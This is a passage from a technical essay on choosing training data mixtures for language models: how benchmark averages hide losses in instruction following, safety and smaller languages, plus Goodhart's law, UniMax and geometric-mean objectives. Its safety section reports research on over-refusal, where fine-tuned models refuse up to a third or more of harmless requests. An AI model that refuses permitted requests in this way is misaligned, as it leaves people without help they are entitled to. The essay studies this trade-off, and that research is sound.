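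To test the method, they mixed instruction following, mathematics and code data, and compared their mixture with 21 others on a regular grid, for four models and three amounts of data. On average, their result was 0.66% worse than the best from the grid. The abstract gives this figure for the loss in each domain, but the results section gives it for overall perplexity. That is a weaker claim, because overall perplexity can be good even when performance in one domain is poor.

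They also report each domain separately, comparing a single mixture's perplexity with the lowest that any grid mixture reached in that domain. The single mixture did worse in 35 of the 36 comparisons. Most of the losses are small, between 0.02 and 0.07. The largest is 0.21, for instruction following in the smallest model with the most data, and in that model the gap grew as the training set grew.

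When Li and colleagues applied their method to the Tülu 3 collection, some domains performed worse than they had under another mixture. They argue that the method keeps any domain from underperforming because diminishing returns prevent any one domain from dominating the mixture. This does keep the shares balanced, but a domain with a balanced share can still perform worse than it would under a different mixture.

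About half of the tokens in the original collection are mathematics. The tuned mixture contains less mathematics, and perplexity on mathematics got worse in all three models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned. The next table shows results for the largest, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and pairs each domain with the benchmark they used to test the same skill.

| Domain | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, tuned | Benchmark | Score, original | Score, tuned |
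|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3.527 | 3.409 | AGIEval | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Knowledge | 1.880 | 1.774 | MMLU | 75.4 | 76.5 |
| Mathematics | 1.290 | 1.374 | GSM8K | 86.1 | 80.4 |
| Code | 1.681 | 1.638 | HumanEval | 44.5 | 68.3 |
| Exact instructions | 2.167 | 2.056 | IFEval | 65.3 | 51.2 |
| Safety | 2.214 | 2.231 | ToxiGen and TruthfulQA | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| Average | 2.127 | 2.080 | | 61.1 | 63.8 |

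The average score rose by 2.7 points while IFEval fell by 14.1, because a 23.8-point gain on HumanEval more than offset the loss. The IFEval drop was nearly three times the whole spread of HumanEval scores among the 7-billion-parameter models in the 460 fine-tuning runs.

IFEval has 541 prompts and GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain falls of 14.1 and 5.7 points. A different training seed might change the size of the falls, but probably not their direction, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also scored lower on both tests, by 6.3 and 3.0 points, while its average rose by 0.3. These are the largest per-domain drops in the results discussed so far, and they are measured against a mixture that developers actually used.

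IFEval fell even though the model had become better at predicting instruction-following text. A developer who checked the perplexity of every domain would have found a small loss in mathematics and an apparent gain in following exact instructions. Li and colleagues suggest that repetition caused the drop in IFEval. Their mixture required more instruction-following data than the collection contained, so the model trained on the same examples many times and may have overfitted to them. They think fresh examples would help, but they didn't test this.

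The third model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, improved on all six benchmarks compared with the original shares, and its average rose by 3.6 points. Its perplexity rose in three of the six domains, again with little relation to the scores. In a second collection, Orca, perplexity didn't predict benchmark results at all. Orca's domains are named after the datasets they came from, and one dataset can contain many kinds of task, so it is hard to say which benchmark each domain should help.

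*TANDEM* reports smaller losses in its fine-tuning experiments. For a model with half a billion parameters, tuning the mixture across six categories of language task lowered none of the category scores relative to equal shares. With 3 billion parameters, five categories improved by 0.5 to 2.4 points and one, word semantics, fell by 0.8. All six categories involve fairly similar reading and classification of text, so there is less room for conflict between them than between mathematics, code and safety.

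A table of accuracies can also suggest losses that aren't there. TANDEM tested its small models from the experiment with scarce data on seven common benchmarks. The paper gives the tuned mixture the best average, 32.92 against 32.85, although the mixture's seven printed scores average 32.4. Compared with equal shares, the tuned mixture lost 5.4 points on ARC-C, 4.9 on PIQA and 3.2 on BoolQ, and gained 7.0 on HellaSwag. These would be large trade-offs in a capable model, but the tuned model had hardly any ability on these tests to lose. It scored 20.3 on ARC-C and 25.6 on HellaSwag, where guessing gets about 25%, and 40.5 on PIQA, where guessing gets about 50%.

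## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law explains some, but not all, of the losses that come from tuning to an average. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, observing that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. For example, inflation may stop following the money supply once a central bank starts to steer the money supply. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

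Goodhart's version is narrower because it applies only when a relationship between two quantities breaks down. In data mixing, that relationship would be that models with higher benchmark averages are more capable in general.

### The four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways the relationship between a metric and the true goal can break down in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They call the goal G and the metric M, and consider someone who keeps only the options with a high M.

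In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus random error:

M = G + error

In data mixing, this variant is the winner's curse. By the earlier rough estimate, about two thirds of the winning mixture's lead is real, so a developer should discount its score but still pick it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can be used to calculate the discount.

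The discount works less well when very large errors are fairly common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on the tail distribution of the gap between metric and goal. They distinguish a weak law, under which optimising the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a case where selection alone caused harm. AI agents wrote solutions to a genetics problem, and the researchers picked the best of N solutions by an easier-to-compute proxy score. In one pool, the full benchmark score of the chosen solution fell as N grew, because a larger draw was more likely to include a faulty solution with an excellent proxy score. In a pool without such solutions, the full score rose and levelled off. A mixture search could fail in the same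 way if one candidate mixture contained the test questions.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Baniecki and colleagues report a likely case. They used RegMix to tune a mixture of 40 source domains for GSM8K and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on it. The model scored 13.5%, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on the untuned mixture. Its bits-per-byte on GSM8K was also worse, although the search was meant to improve it. They trained only one model per mixture, but the gap is much too large to be explained by which questions were in the test. They point out that RegMix's random proxy mixtures tend to cluster around the starting shares, so the mixture with the best predicted result can lie outside the range that the proxies covered.

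In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the relationship between a metric and its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher training students in general test-taking skills, which raises their scores on two tests and weakens the link between the two scores. The Reddit flashcards in the Olmo 3 trials may have had a similar effect, since they improved multiple-choice results but not written answers. A developer can also set the metric directly by training on the test. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) did this deliberately with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In one setup, it scored 97.7% on Natural Questions without access to any documents, while the best ordinary model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 50.2%.

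Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. If developers buy whichever dataset raises their average score the most, companies that sell data have a reason to write text that resembles the benchmarks. A developer who collects all the data and runs the search alone doesn't have this problem.

### Three failures with different remedies

The label "Goodhart's law" covers three failures in data mixing that need different remedies. The average can have the wrong weights, so that it rises while the model becomes less useful. A score can be high by chance and fall when the developer retrains the model. Or a gain can be real but narrow, so that the model improves on the benchmark but not at the wider skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

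To separate them, suppose each domain has one benchmark, and measure everything as a change from the reference mixture. Let fᵢ be the measured change on benchmark i, bᵢ the change the developer would find after averaging over many training runs and many similar questions, sᵢ the change in the wider skill, and wᵢ the importance of that skill to users, with the weights adding up to 1. The measured average then exceeds the true benefit to users by

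(1/n) Σ(fᵢ − bᵢ) + (1/n) Σ(bᵢ − sᵢ) + Σ(1/n − wᵢ)sᵢ

These terms are the luck, the narrowness and the error in the weights. In an invented example, a model's users care 20% about coding and 80% about reading. The tuned mixture raises the coding score by 6 points, but the gain is 4 points in new runs and only 1 point on other coding tests. The reading score falls by 2 points however the developer measures it. The measured average, which weights the two domains equally, rises by 2 points, while the benefit to users falls by 1.4. Of the 3.4-point gap, luck accounts for 1.0, narrowness for 1.5 and the weights for 0.9.

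| Failure | Remedy | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Change the weights, or limit the permitted drop in important domains | More training runs or more questions |
| Lucky scores | Retrain the chosen mixture with new seeds and test it on new questions | Different weights |
| Narrow gains | Test the same skill with other benchmarks, and tune on a more varied set | More questions of the same kind |

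Developers should first check whether the apparent gain is due to chance, because it may disappear when they retrain the model, leaving nothing else to explain. The weights in the average are the hardest to get right, since no experiment can determine how much a point on a coding test is worth compared with a point on a reading test. Using an unweighted average still involves that decision, because it treats the two points as equally valuable.

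### Is masking Goodhart's law at all?

A sceptic could argue that an average which hides a loss is not a case of Goodhart's law, because no statistical relationship has collapsed. In the earlier invented example, the mathematics, coding and reading scores were exact and fully represented their subjects, so their average was still an accurate measure of average performance. The tuned mixture raised that average but lowered coding and reading, and the separate scores showed both losses. On this view, the developer traded some coding and reading performance for better mathematics, which was perhaps a bad decision.

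Averages can also hide weaknesses in models that nobody tuned to raise the average. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how evenly models performed across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks. They found that the overall score is more likely to exaggerate how broadly competent a model is when its performance is uneven.

The best reply is that few people care about the average for its own sake. They use it as a stand-in for broad competence, and it works well when comparing models of different sizes. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so the one with the higher average is usually also the better programmer. A simple model of this is

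score on domain i = X + dᵢ

where X is general capability and dᵢ is the model's particular strength or weakness in that domain. When X varies a lot, the average is a good guide to every domain. But a mixture search holds model size and training length fixed, so X varies much less and most of the remaining differences are trades between domains. The average then says little about whether any one domain improved. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar structure, in which a metric and a goal share a cause and stop being correlated once that cause is fixed. Belenki and colleagues' models of equal size fit this picture: the ones that predicted code better had slightly lower accuracy on general tests.

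Calling the result Goodhart's law adds nothing when a developer has chosen the weights deliberately and looks at every domain that matters. Poolside did both with its coding model, and simply gave up some everyday reasoning for better programming. The term is useful when someone uses the average to judge abilities it doesn't include. Reading per-domain results doesn't fully solve that problem, because they can't reveal losses in domains that have no benchmark.

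### What happens to benchmarks outside the target?

If the reply is right, selecting training data to suit some benchmarks should make scores on them a worse guide to scores on others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested this with BETR, a method developed at Apple. BETR compares web pages with questions from the benchmarks' training sets, ranks the pages by their similarity to the closest questions and keeps the top 10% of the text. Like mixture tuning, it fits the training data to a chosen set of tests, but it selects individual documents instead of setting each source domain's share.

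The researchers selected data for ten common benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge, everyday reasoning and language, and held out 39 others. They also selected data for the 39 and held out the ten, and compared both approaches with a general quality filter. The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from two large web collections.

| Training text | RefinedWeb: the 10 | RefinedWeb: the 39 | Nemotron-CC: the 10 | Nemotron-CC: the 39 |
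|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| General quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| Selected for the 10 | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| Selected for the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

On RefinedWeb, selecting for the ten benchmarks raised their average by 3.2 points but left the average of the other 39 flat. Among those 39, scores on symbolic problem solving, which includes arithmetic and logic puzzles, fell from 22.5 to 20.8, while the other four groups of tests improved. On Nemotron-CC, selecting for the ten also raised the average of the other 39, by 3.5 points. But in both collections the general filter did about 2 points better on the other 39, even though it did worse on the ten. A developer who compared the two methods only on the ten benchmarks would have chosen the one that was worse on the rest.

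The models did get better at the kinds of question in the ten benchmarks, and leaked answers don't explain the gains. In smaller runs, it made almost no difference whether the researchers matched pages to the benchmarks' training questions or their test questions, or whether they removed text that overlapped with the tests. But the assumption that ten varied benchmarks represent general ability was wrong, and the paper calls this a case of Goodhart's law.

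Narrower targets caused larger losses on other tests. When the researchers selected data for HellaSwag alone, its score rose from 56.1 to 61.5, but TriviaQA fell from 33.7 to 15.6 and WebQuestions from 19.8 to 7.8. Noise can't explain these falls, since ten repeated runs on another selection of the data had standard deviations of only 0.8 and 1.3 points on those two tests. Scores on the ten held-out tasks stayed flat as the target grew from one to five of the other benchmarks, then rose steadily as it grew to 39.

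### When gains spread

Tuning a mixture for one benchmark often improves scores on other tests of the same skill. Baniecki and colleagues used their method, LinMix, to tune mixtures for one benchmark at a time, then tested each mixture on a related benchmark that the search had not used. Compared with the untuned mixture, the one tuned for MBPP raised HumanEval from 21.3% to 28.0%, and the one tuned for GSM8K raised MATH from 16.2% to 26.6%. But the published results don't include the mathematics mixture's scores on coding or everyday reasoning, where a hidden loss would be.

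*FastMix* provides the best evidence of gains across subjects. The method trains a single proxy model and adjusts each source's share of the data during training. It raises the share if a training step on that source would also reduce the loss on the target questions, and lowers it if the step would increase that loss. In the fine-tuning experiment, *FastMix* chose shares for eight kinds of data, with only GSM8K and a set of Chinese university entrance questions in mathematics as its targets. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture beat models trained on mixtures from rival methods on all four tests reported. Two of the tests were in mathematics, but the others were LiveCodeBench, for programming, and GPQA-Diamond, for graduate-level science. The four scores averaged 65.4, compared with 59.9 for the runner-up, CLIMB.

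This shows that tuning for a mathematics target can produce a model that is also good at other things. Whether coding improved relative to an untuned mixture is still unclear, because the reported lead is over rival methods that used the same two benchmarks. Those rivals also had only 64 proxy runs each, compared with 512 in the original RegMix experiment.

The search target wasn't purely mathematical either. FastMix minimises

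validation loss + β × training loss + λ × (p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

with β around 0.1 and λ around 0.00001. The validation loss comes from the mathematics questions, but the training loss covers all eight sources, including code and science. The last term penalises mixtures that concentrate on a few sources. Both additions are there to stop the search from overfitting to its target, so the result partly shows that such guards can work. The developers add that in their industrial experience the penalty on concentrated mixtures may not do much, and that a strict cap on repeating data, for instance at three times, is more reliable.

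Larger models may also lose less on other tasks when they are trained toward a narrow target. *Learning What to Predict* (2026) used feedback from a few tasks to guide continued pretraining. Scores on MMLU, which wasn't one of those tasks, barely changed in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters but fell in one with half a billion. If the same is true of tuning data mixtures, a small proxy model could exaggerate the losses in the larger model a developer plans to release.

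Transfer between groups of benchmarks can also run in only one direction. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), selecting text for a group of seven tasks helped a separate group of three about as much as selecting for the three, but selecting for the three did not help the seven. A developer who had tested only the first direction would have concluded that the choice of target hardly matters.

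### Gains that don't leave the benchmark

Setting aside half of a benchmark's questions can fail to reveal that a model's gains are narrow. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. Accuracy on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on True Detective, a related test, stayed near 28%. The True Detective result is only weak evidence that the skill didn't spread, because guessing gets about 24% and the test may have been too hard.

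Training on reworded MBPP problems did improve results beyond those problems, raising scores on the unseen half of MBPP by 7 points and on HumanEval by 12. But this kind of contamination is a particular problem for mixture searches because it is common and hard to remove. Spiesberger and colleagues found reworded versions of every MBPP test problem in Olmo 3's training data, and no single standard filter removed more than 0.3% of the duplicates they found. If one source contains more of these duplicates than others, a search that scores mixtures partly on MBPP will tend to give that source a larger share, whether or not it improves the model's programming more generally.

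Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark next to each target benchmark. The control is a different test of the same skill, on which the model already scores well above chance. It has to differ from the target in more than wording. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) cites earlier work on IFBench, a test of exact instruction following, in which models trained on a small set of constraints did poorly on new ones. A useful control for a mixture tuned on IFEval would therefore contain kinds of instruction that appear neither in IFEval nor in the training data written for it.

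## What happens to safety and smaller languages, which few benchmarks measure?

A mixture search can damage a model's safety or its performance in a smaller language while lowering the average little or not at all. The averages developers tune to often include one safety score or none, and usually no scores in languages other than English. When one team fine-tuned a model without safety data, the model lost 18 points on safety, and gains of less than 2 points on each of the other benchmarks would have offset that loss in the average. Developers can't solve this by adding more and more safety data, because models then start to refuse harmless requests.

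### Counting the benchmarks

The table counts the scores in three averages from earlier sections.

| Average | Scores | Safety | Languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmix*, for pretraining | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| *Tulu 3* development benchmarks, for fine-tuning | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| *Thomson* overall average, for finished models | 24 | 2 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues list 51 tasks for Olmix, though they state a total of 52. A third of the listed tasks are versions of a single coding test, MBPP, in 17 programming languages. The list includes a benchmark each for Haskell and MATLAB but none for Spanish or Hindi.

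Leaving safety out of a pretraining benchmark suite is reasonable, because developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests later, in fine-tuning. Leaving out smaller languages is harder to defend, since a model probably learns most of what it knows about a language in pretraining. That omission matters less for Olmo 3, whose sources are mostly English text and code, than it would for a multilingual model tuned with the same suite.

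In fine-tuning, safety makes up one twelfth of the Tülu 3 development average. The ADMIRE-BayesOpt search by Chen and colleagues targets the same 12 benchmarks, so safety should have the same weight there. Other languages have no weight, though the three example mixtures from those runs contained 10% to 21% multilingual data from the Aya dataset. That data can raise the average only by improving English results, so a search free to move far from the hand-chosen proportions would be unlikely to keep it.

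### Removing the safety data

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports a repeat of its fine-tuning without the safety data. The safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and the average of all 12 scores fell from 60.1 to 58.0. The drop in safety accounts for 1.5 of the 2.1 points lost. The other 11 scores fell by about 0.6 points on average.

This loss was visible in the average, which fell by 2.1 points. That is well outside the noise, since the developers also repeated their normal fine-tuning with different seeds and got averages between 59.8 and 60.1. A smaller loss would be easier to miss, because a 3.6-point fall in safety would lower the average by only 0.3, which is no more than the difference between seeds. A mixture search also changes the other scores, and if each of them had risen by 1.7 points, the average would have stayed at 60.1 with safety at 74.7.

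A search might cut the safety data that far, because safety scores seem to change very little with the amount of safety data until there is almost none. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which about 5% of refusal examples was often enough to make a model respond safely to around 95% of toxic prompts. The three example mixtures from the 460 fine-tuning runs contained 9% to 17% safety data. If most of the others were similar, a surrogate fitted to them would predict that cutting safety data barely lowers safety scores, and only proxy runs with very little of it could show where the drop begins.

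Safety results also depend on when the model is tested. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on data with different proportions of safety examples. It measured how often they gave harmful answers, then fine-tuned them further and measured again. A higher proportion of safety data made the models safer in both tests, but safety improved faster in the second. Very high proportions brought no meaningful gain in the first test and made the models noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

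A developer who tests safety only once, right after fine-tuning, will therefore undervalue the extra safety data. Customers who later fine-tune the model would lose the protection, and no benchmark in the developer's average would have measured that loss.

Tuning to an average doesn't always harm safety. In Li, Liu and Xing's experiments, the tuned mixture that lowered IFEval by 14 points also raised the largest model's safety score by 5 points. But safety has so little weight in the average that such a gain is mostly a by-product of whatever else the search was improving.

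### Needless refusals

Too much safety data can make a model refuse harmless requests, a problem researchers call over-refusal. A safety score alone can't show this, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Researchers therefore measure over-refusal with separate tests, such as XSTest.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off. The researchers fine-tuned models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on adversarial prompts alone. They then repeated the training, alternating the same prompts, in the same order, with an equal number of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving a harmful answer). The ranges in the table cover two versions of the training.

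| | 8 billion, adversarial only | 8 billion, mixed | 3 billion, adversarial only | 3 billion, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 2–3% | 5–8% | 1% | 3–7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks | 74–84% | 30–51% | 90–94% | 52–72% |
| Refusals of plain harmless requests | 32–36% | 14–17% | 44–55% | 14–19% |

A model that refuses a third of plain harmless requests is close to useless, yet on a test of jailbreaks alone it looks like the best of the 8-billion-parameter models. To fix this, the researchers added other data, which halved the share of safety data without removing any of it.

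*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes the same effect in reverse. The developers increased the number of harmful prompts behind their refusal examples from 50 to 465 but left the amount of general data unchanged, so its share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share of general data fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests it should have answered, such as one from a user who wanted to help a friend in crisis, until the developers added more examples of that kind.

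The developers then tried a range of compositions, and intermediate ones beat the extremes on both measures. The one they recommend scored 93.8% on safety (15 of 16 harmful prompts) and 8.8% on over-refusal (3 of 34 harmless prompts). One more unsafe answer would have lowered the safety score by about 6 points, and the developers say the sample is too small to distinguish the three best compositions. They tested the final model on larger sets of 218 and 184 prompts.

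The kind of safety data also matters, sometimes more than the amount. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K mixed with safety data from either Aegis or BeaverTails. A small amount of Aegis data greatly reduced the success rate of attacks, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With BeaverTails, the models became less safe as the share of safety data grew. The researchers suspect that noisy examples interfered with what the models had already learned. Where safety improved, the models generally also refused more harmless requests.

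Some of the surrogates that developers use can't represent a benefit that reverses, as when adding safety data helps up to a point and then hurts. In the exponential formula behind Data Mixing Laws and Olmix, moving data steadily from one source to another either always helps a given benchmark or always hurts it.

Adding an over-refusal test to the average helps, but less than it might seem. If safety and the rate of answering harmless requests count equally, a model that refuses everything scores 100 and 0, a model that refuses nothing scores 0 and 100, and both average 50. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* used a harmonic mean instead, which gives both models 0. *Tulu 3* included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in its training data and found that this reduced over-refusal.

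### Choosing a language mixture with English tests

English benchmarks can favour a training mixture that is bad for other languages. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) pretrained search models, which find the documents that match a query, with different proportions of English. On BEIR, a collection of English search tasks, more English was always better, so a developer who tuned to BEIR would have chosen the all-English mixture. On MIRACL and MLDR, which test many languages, results improved up to 60% English and then dropped sharply.

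Most of this pattern disappeared once the developers fine-tuned the models. The all-English mixture still came first on BEIR, but only barely ahead of the mixture with 20% English. On MLDR, the 20% mixture was now the best, and considerably better than the 60% mixture. The fine-tuning data covered several languages, which may have partly made up for what the English-heavy models had missed. The developers chose 20% English for their final models, which improved results in other languages and lost almost nothing in English. An English-only average would have led them to choose the all-English mixture for a tiny gain.

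Small languages can lose most of their data when the English share of a training mixture grows. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied that share from 0% to 100% of a 100-billion-token budget. The table shows some of the resulting amounts, in billions of tokens.

| Language | No English | 50% English | 90% English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
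| Arabic | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Greek | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Bengali | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Raising English from 50% to 90% of the training mixture less than doubles the English data but removes about four fifths of everything else. Since a model usually learns more from the first examples of a language than from later ones, it will probably lose more in a smaller language such as Bengali than it gains in English.

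Results by language are more mixed than this suggests, because languages also help each other. *Centurio* (2025) trained models to handle images and text in 100 languages, giving English a fixed share of the instruction data and dividing the rest equally among the other 99. At 50% English, each of the others had about 0.5%. Every group of languages, from those with the most available text to those with the least, did best when English made up 25% to 75% of this data. Within that range, languages with little text gained from more multilingual data, while those with a lot gained from more English.

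The researchers attribute part of this split to their choice of tests. The tests that improved most with multilingual data also covered the most low-resource languages. An average over tests therefore depends on which languages each test includes, and a developer could shift the best share of English just by adding or dropping a test.

Tests in smaller languages also tend to be small. *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026) evaluated models in 65 languages, partly on how well they pick out names in a text. That test has 10,000 examples for each of the six best-resourced languages, but only 100 for some low-resource ones. If each example were a single right-or-wrong answer and a model got half of them right, the standard error would be 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 5 with 100. Adding a benchmark for every small language to the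 average would give those languages some weight, but many of those scores would be noisy.

The same researchers adjusted each language's share during training to spread the gains more evenly. They tried two quite different rules on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Both rules gave extra data to roughly the same five languages, all low-resource except Malay. So an automatic search can favour smaller languages if its target includes them.

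### Equal shares with a limit on repetition

Developers can also set the shares of languages without using any benchmark. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, proposed giving every language the same amount of training, except where that would mean repeating its text too often. The share of language j is

pⱼ = min(u, k · Nⱼ / R)

where k · Nⱼ / R is the limit on repetition that Olmix also uses (at most k passes over the available text), and u is an equal share for all the languages that have enough text. The developer sets u so that the shares add up to 1. A language with too little text gets all of it k times, and the others divide what is left equally.

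The usual alternative is temperature sampling, which makes each language's share proportional to Nⱼ raised to a power below 1. This gives small languages more than their share of the available data but doesn't limit how often that data is repeated. The next table compares the two methods for three hypothetical languages in a training run of 120 billion tokens. Temperature sampling uses a power of 0.3, and UniMax allows at most four passes over each language's data.

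| Language | Tokens available | Proportional to size | Temperature sampling | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 billion | 96.0% | 65.1% | 46.7% |
| Medium | 40 billion | 3.8% | 24.8% | 46.7% |
| Small | 2 billion | 0.2% | 10.1% | 6.7% |

Under temperature sampling, the model trains on the small language's text six times and uses only three quarters of the medium language's text. UniMax stops at four passes for the small language and gives the freed training to languages that still have unused text. Chung and colleagues tested both methods at several model sizes and found that UniMax did better on multilingual benchmarks, an advantage that persisted in larger models. They used UniMax to train a set of models on text in 107 languages.

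In Olmix, the limit only restricts a search for the best average. Below the limit, a source's share depends on how much it improves benchmark scores, so a language with no benchmark could get no data. Under UniMax, a language's share doesn't depend on whether anyone has written a test for it.

UniMax protects smaller languages' share of the training data, but it doesn't ensure that the model performs well in them. Some languages are harder to learn than others or have fewer close relatives in the mixture, so a model trained on equal shares can still perform much better in some languages than in others. UniMax also sharply reduces the largest language's share, which falls from 96% to less than half in the example. And since the shares aren't based on the model's results, a developer who uses UniMax still has to test the model in each language.

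### Two models with the same average

An overall average can hide large differences in safety. In the benchmark table of *Thomson*, the technical report from Thomson Reuters, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic have the same overall average of 75.7. On political neutrality, which the report lists under safety and values, Kimi K3 scores 33.5 and Sonnet 5 scores 82.3. The table compares finished models from different companies, not data mixtures, so it can't show what a change in training data would do.

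Political neutrality is one of 24 scores in the average, so a 49-point gap on it changes the average by only 2 points. Kimi K3 would lead 77.6 to 75.4 without it, but its lower neutrality score almost exactly cancels out its better results in mathematics, coding and several other areas.

The overall average also leaves out adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The report sensibly excludes it because proprietary models probably have extra safeguards that outsiders can't see, so a comparison with open models wouldn't be fair. But the omission affects the ranking of open models too. Snowdon is a version of Qwen3.5 that a joint lab of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London retrained to change its values. Its overall average is 73.6, compared with 73.0 for the original, and its neutrality score is 34 points higher. Its adversarial testing score,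 however, fell from 95.9 to 78.8. If that score counted as a 25th benchmark, the original Qwen3.5 would be ahead by 0.1 points.

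## Do the geometric mean and worst-case objectives protect every domain?

Neither objective protects every domain. Both give extra weight to low scores, and the data used to raise those scores often replaces data for domains that already score well. In the invented example with mathematics, coding and reading, tuning to the geometric mean lowers the reading score slightly more than tuning to the plain average does, and maximising the lowest score lowers it further. Real searches with these objectives have found some good mixtures, but it is often unclear how much the objective contributed.

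### What the geometric mean changes

The geometric mean multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root:

G = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

Raising the score fᵢ on one of n benchmarks by one point raises the geometric mean G by about G / (n · fᵢ), so the gain is larger when the score is low. With scores of 20 and 80, the geometric mean is 40. Raising the 20 to 21 increases it to 40.99, while raising the 80 to 81 increases it to 40.25. The arithmetic mean would rise by half a point in either case.

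For the invented example, the best mixture is the one where the slope of each score curve, divided by the score itself, is the same for all three subjects:

30 / [√a · (20 + 60√a)] = 15 / [√b · (50 + 30√b)] = 5 / [√c · (80 + 10√c)]

The solution gives 75.0% of the data to mathematics, 23.4% to coding and 1.6% to reading. The scores in those domains are 72.0, 64.5 and 81.3, compared with 73.1, 63.3 and 81.5 for the mixture with the best plain average. Coding recovers 1.2 of the 4 points it had lost. Reading loses another 0.2, because it has the highest score and a point lost there lowers the objective least.

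The two mixtures are so similar because the scores are fairly close together. When that is true, the geometric mean is roughly

mean − variance / (2 × mean)

so it works like a plain average with a penalty for uneven scores. At the best-average mixture the penalty is only about 0.4 points.

The geometric mean penalizes unevenness between domains rather than losses. When a high score falls, the scores become more even, so the loss can lower the geometric mean less than the arithmetic mean. In the Tülu 3 run without safety data, the safety score fell by 18 points. Gains of 1.7 points on each of the other 11 scores would have offset that fall in the arithmetic mean. In the geometric mean, it would have been enough for each of the others to rise by 2% of its own value, or about 1.2 points on average.

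HumanEval would lose protection in the same way. Among the 7-billion-parameter models in the 460 fine-tuning runs, HumanEval scores ranged from about 89 to 94 and PopQA scores from about 19 to 20. Falling from the top to the bottom of the HumanEval range lowers a plain average five times as much as doing the same on PopQA. The two falls lower a geometric mean by about the same amount, because each is roughly 5%. A developer who switched to the geometric mean to protect programming in those runs would have made programming count for less.

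### Thomson's search

The Thomson models, from Thomson Reuters, are two open Qwen models with further training. One stage of that training was direct preference optimisation, in which a model sees pairs of answers to the same question and learns to favour the better one. The team used a geometric mean to choose the data for this stage, and adapted the search from ADMIRE-BayesOpt, which some team members had also worked on.

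*Thomson* attributes the choice to the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which builds on abilities the model already has. A mixture that leaves the model much weaker in one area could limit what it learns later.

The search moved from a small proxy model towards the target model, like the more elaborate version of ADMIRE-BayesOpt, but it finished with runs on the target model alone. These final runs mattered because the best mixture for the proxy would have done worse on the target model than the team's hand-made mixture.

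The final mixture scored 0.70 on the objective, compared with 0.20 for the hand-made one. It also had the highest arithmetic mean over all the validation tasks, including tasks that the search had not used. This makes it hard to tell whether the geometric mean was responsible for the result, because a developer who picked from the tested mixtures by arithmetic mean would have chosen the same one. The account of the search compares the tuned mixture with the hand-made one but includes no control search aimed at the arithmetic mean. Such a search would have tried different mixtures and might have found a better or worse one.

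The figures 0.20 and 0.70 are also not benchmark scores. The team standardised the score on each task and then added a constant to keep every value positive, since a geometric mean needs positive numbers. The constant affects which mixture wins. Suppose mixture A has standardised scores of −1 and 2 on two tasks, and mixture B has 0 and 0.8. A has the higher arithmetic mean. After adding a constant k, the products that decide the geometric mean are

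A: (k − 1)(k + 2) = k² + k − 2

B: k(k + 0.8) = k² + 0.8k

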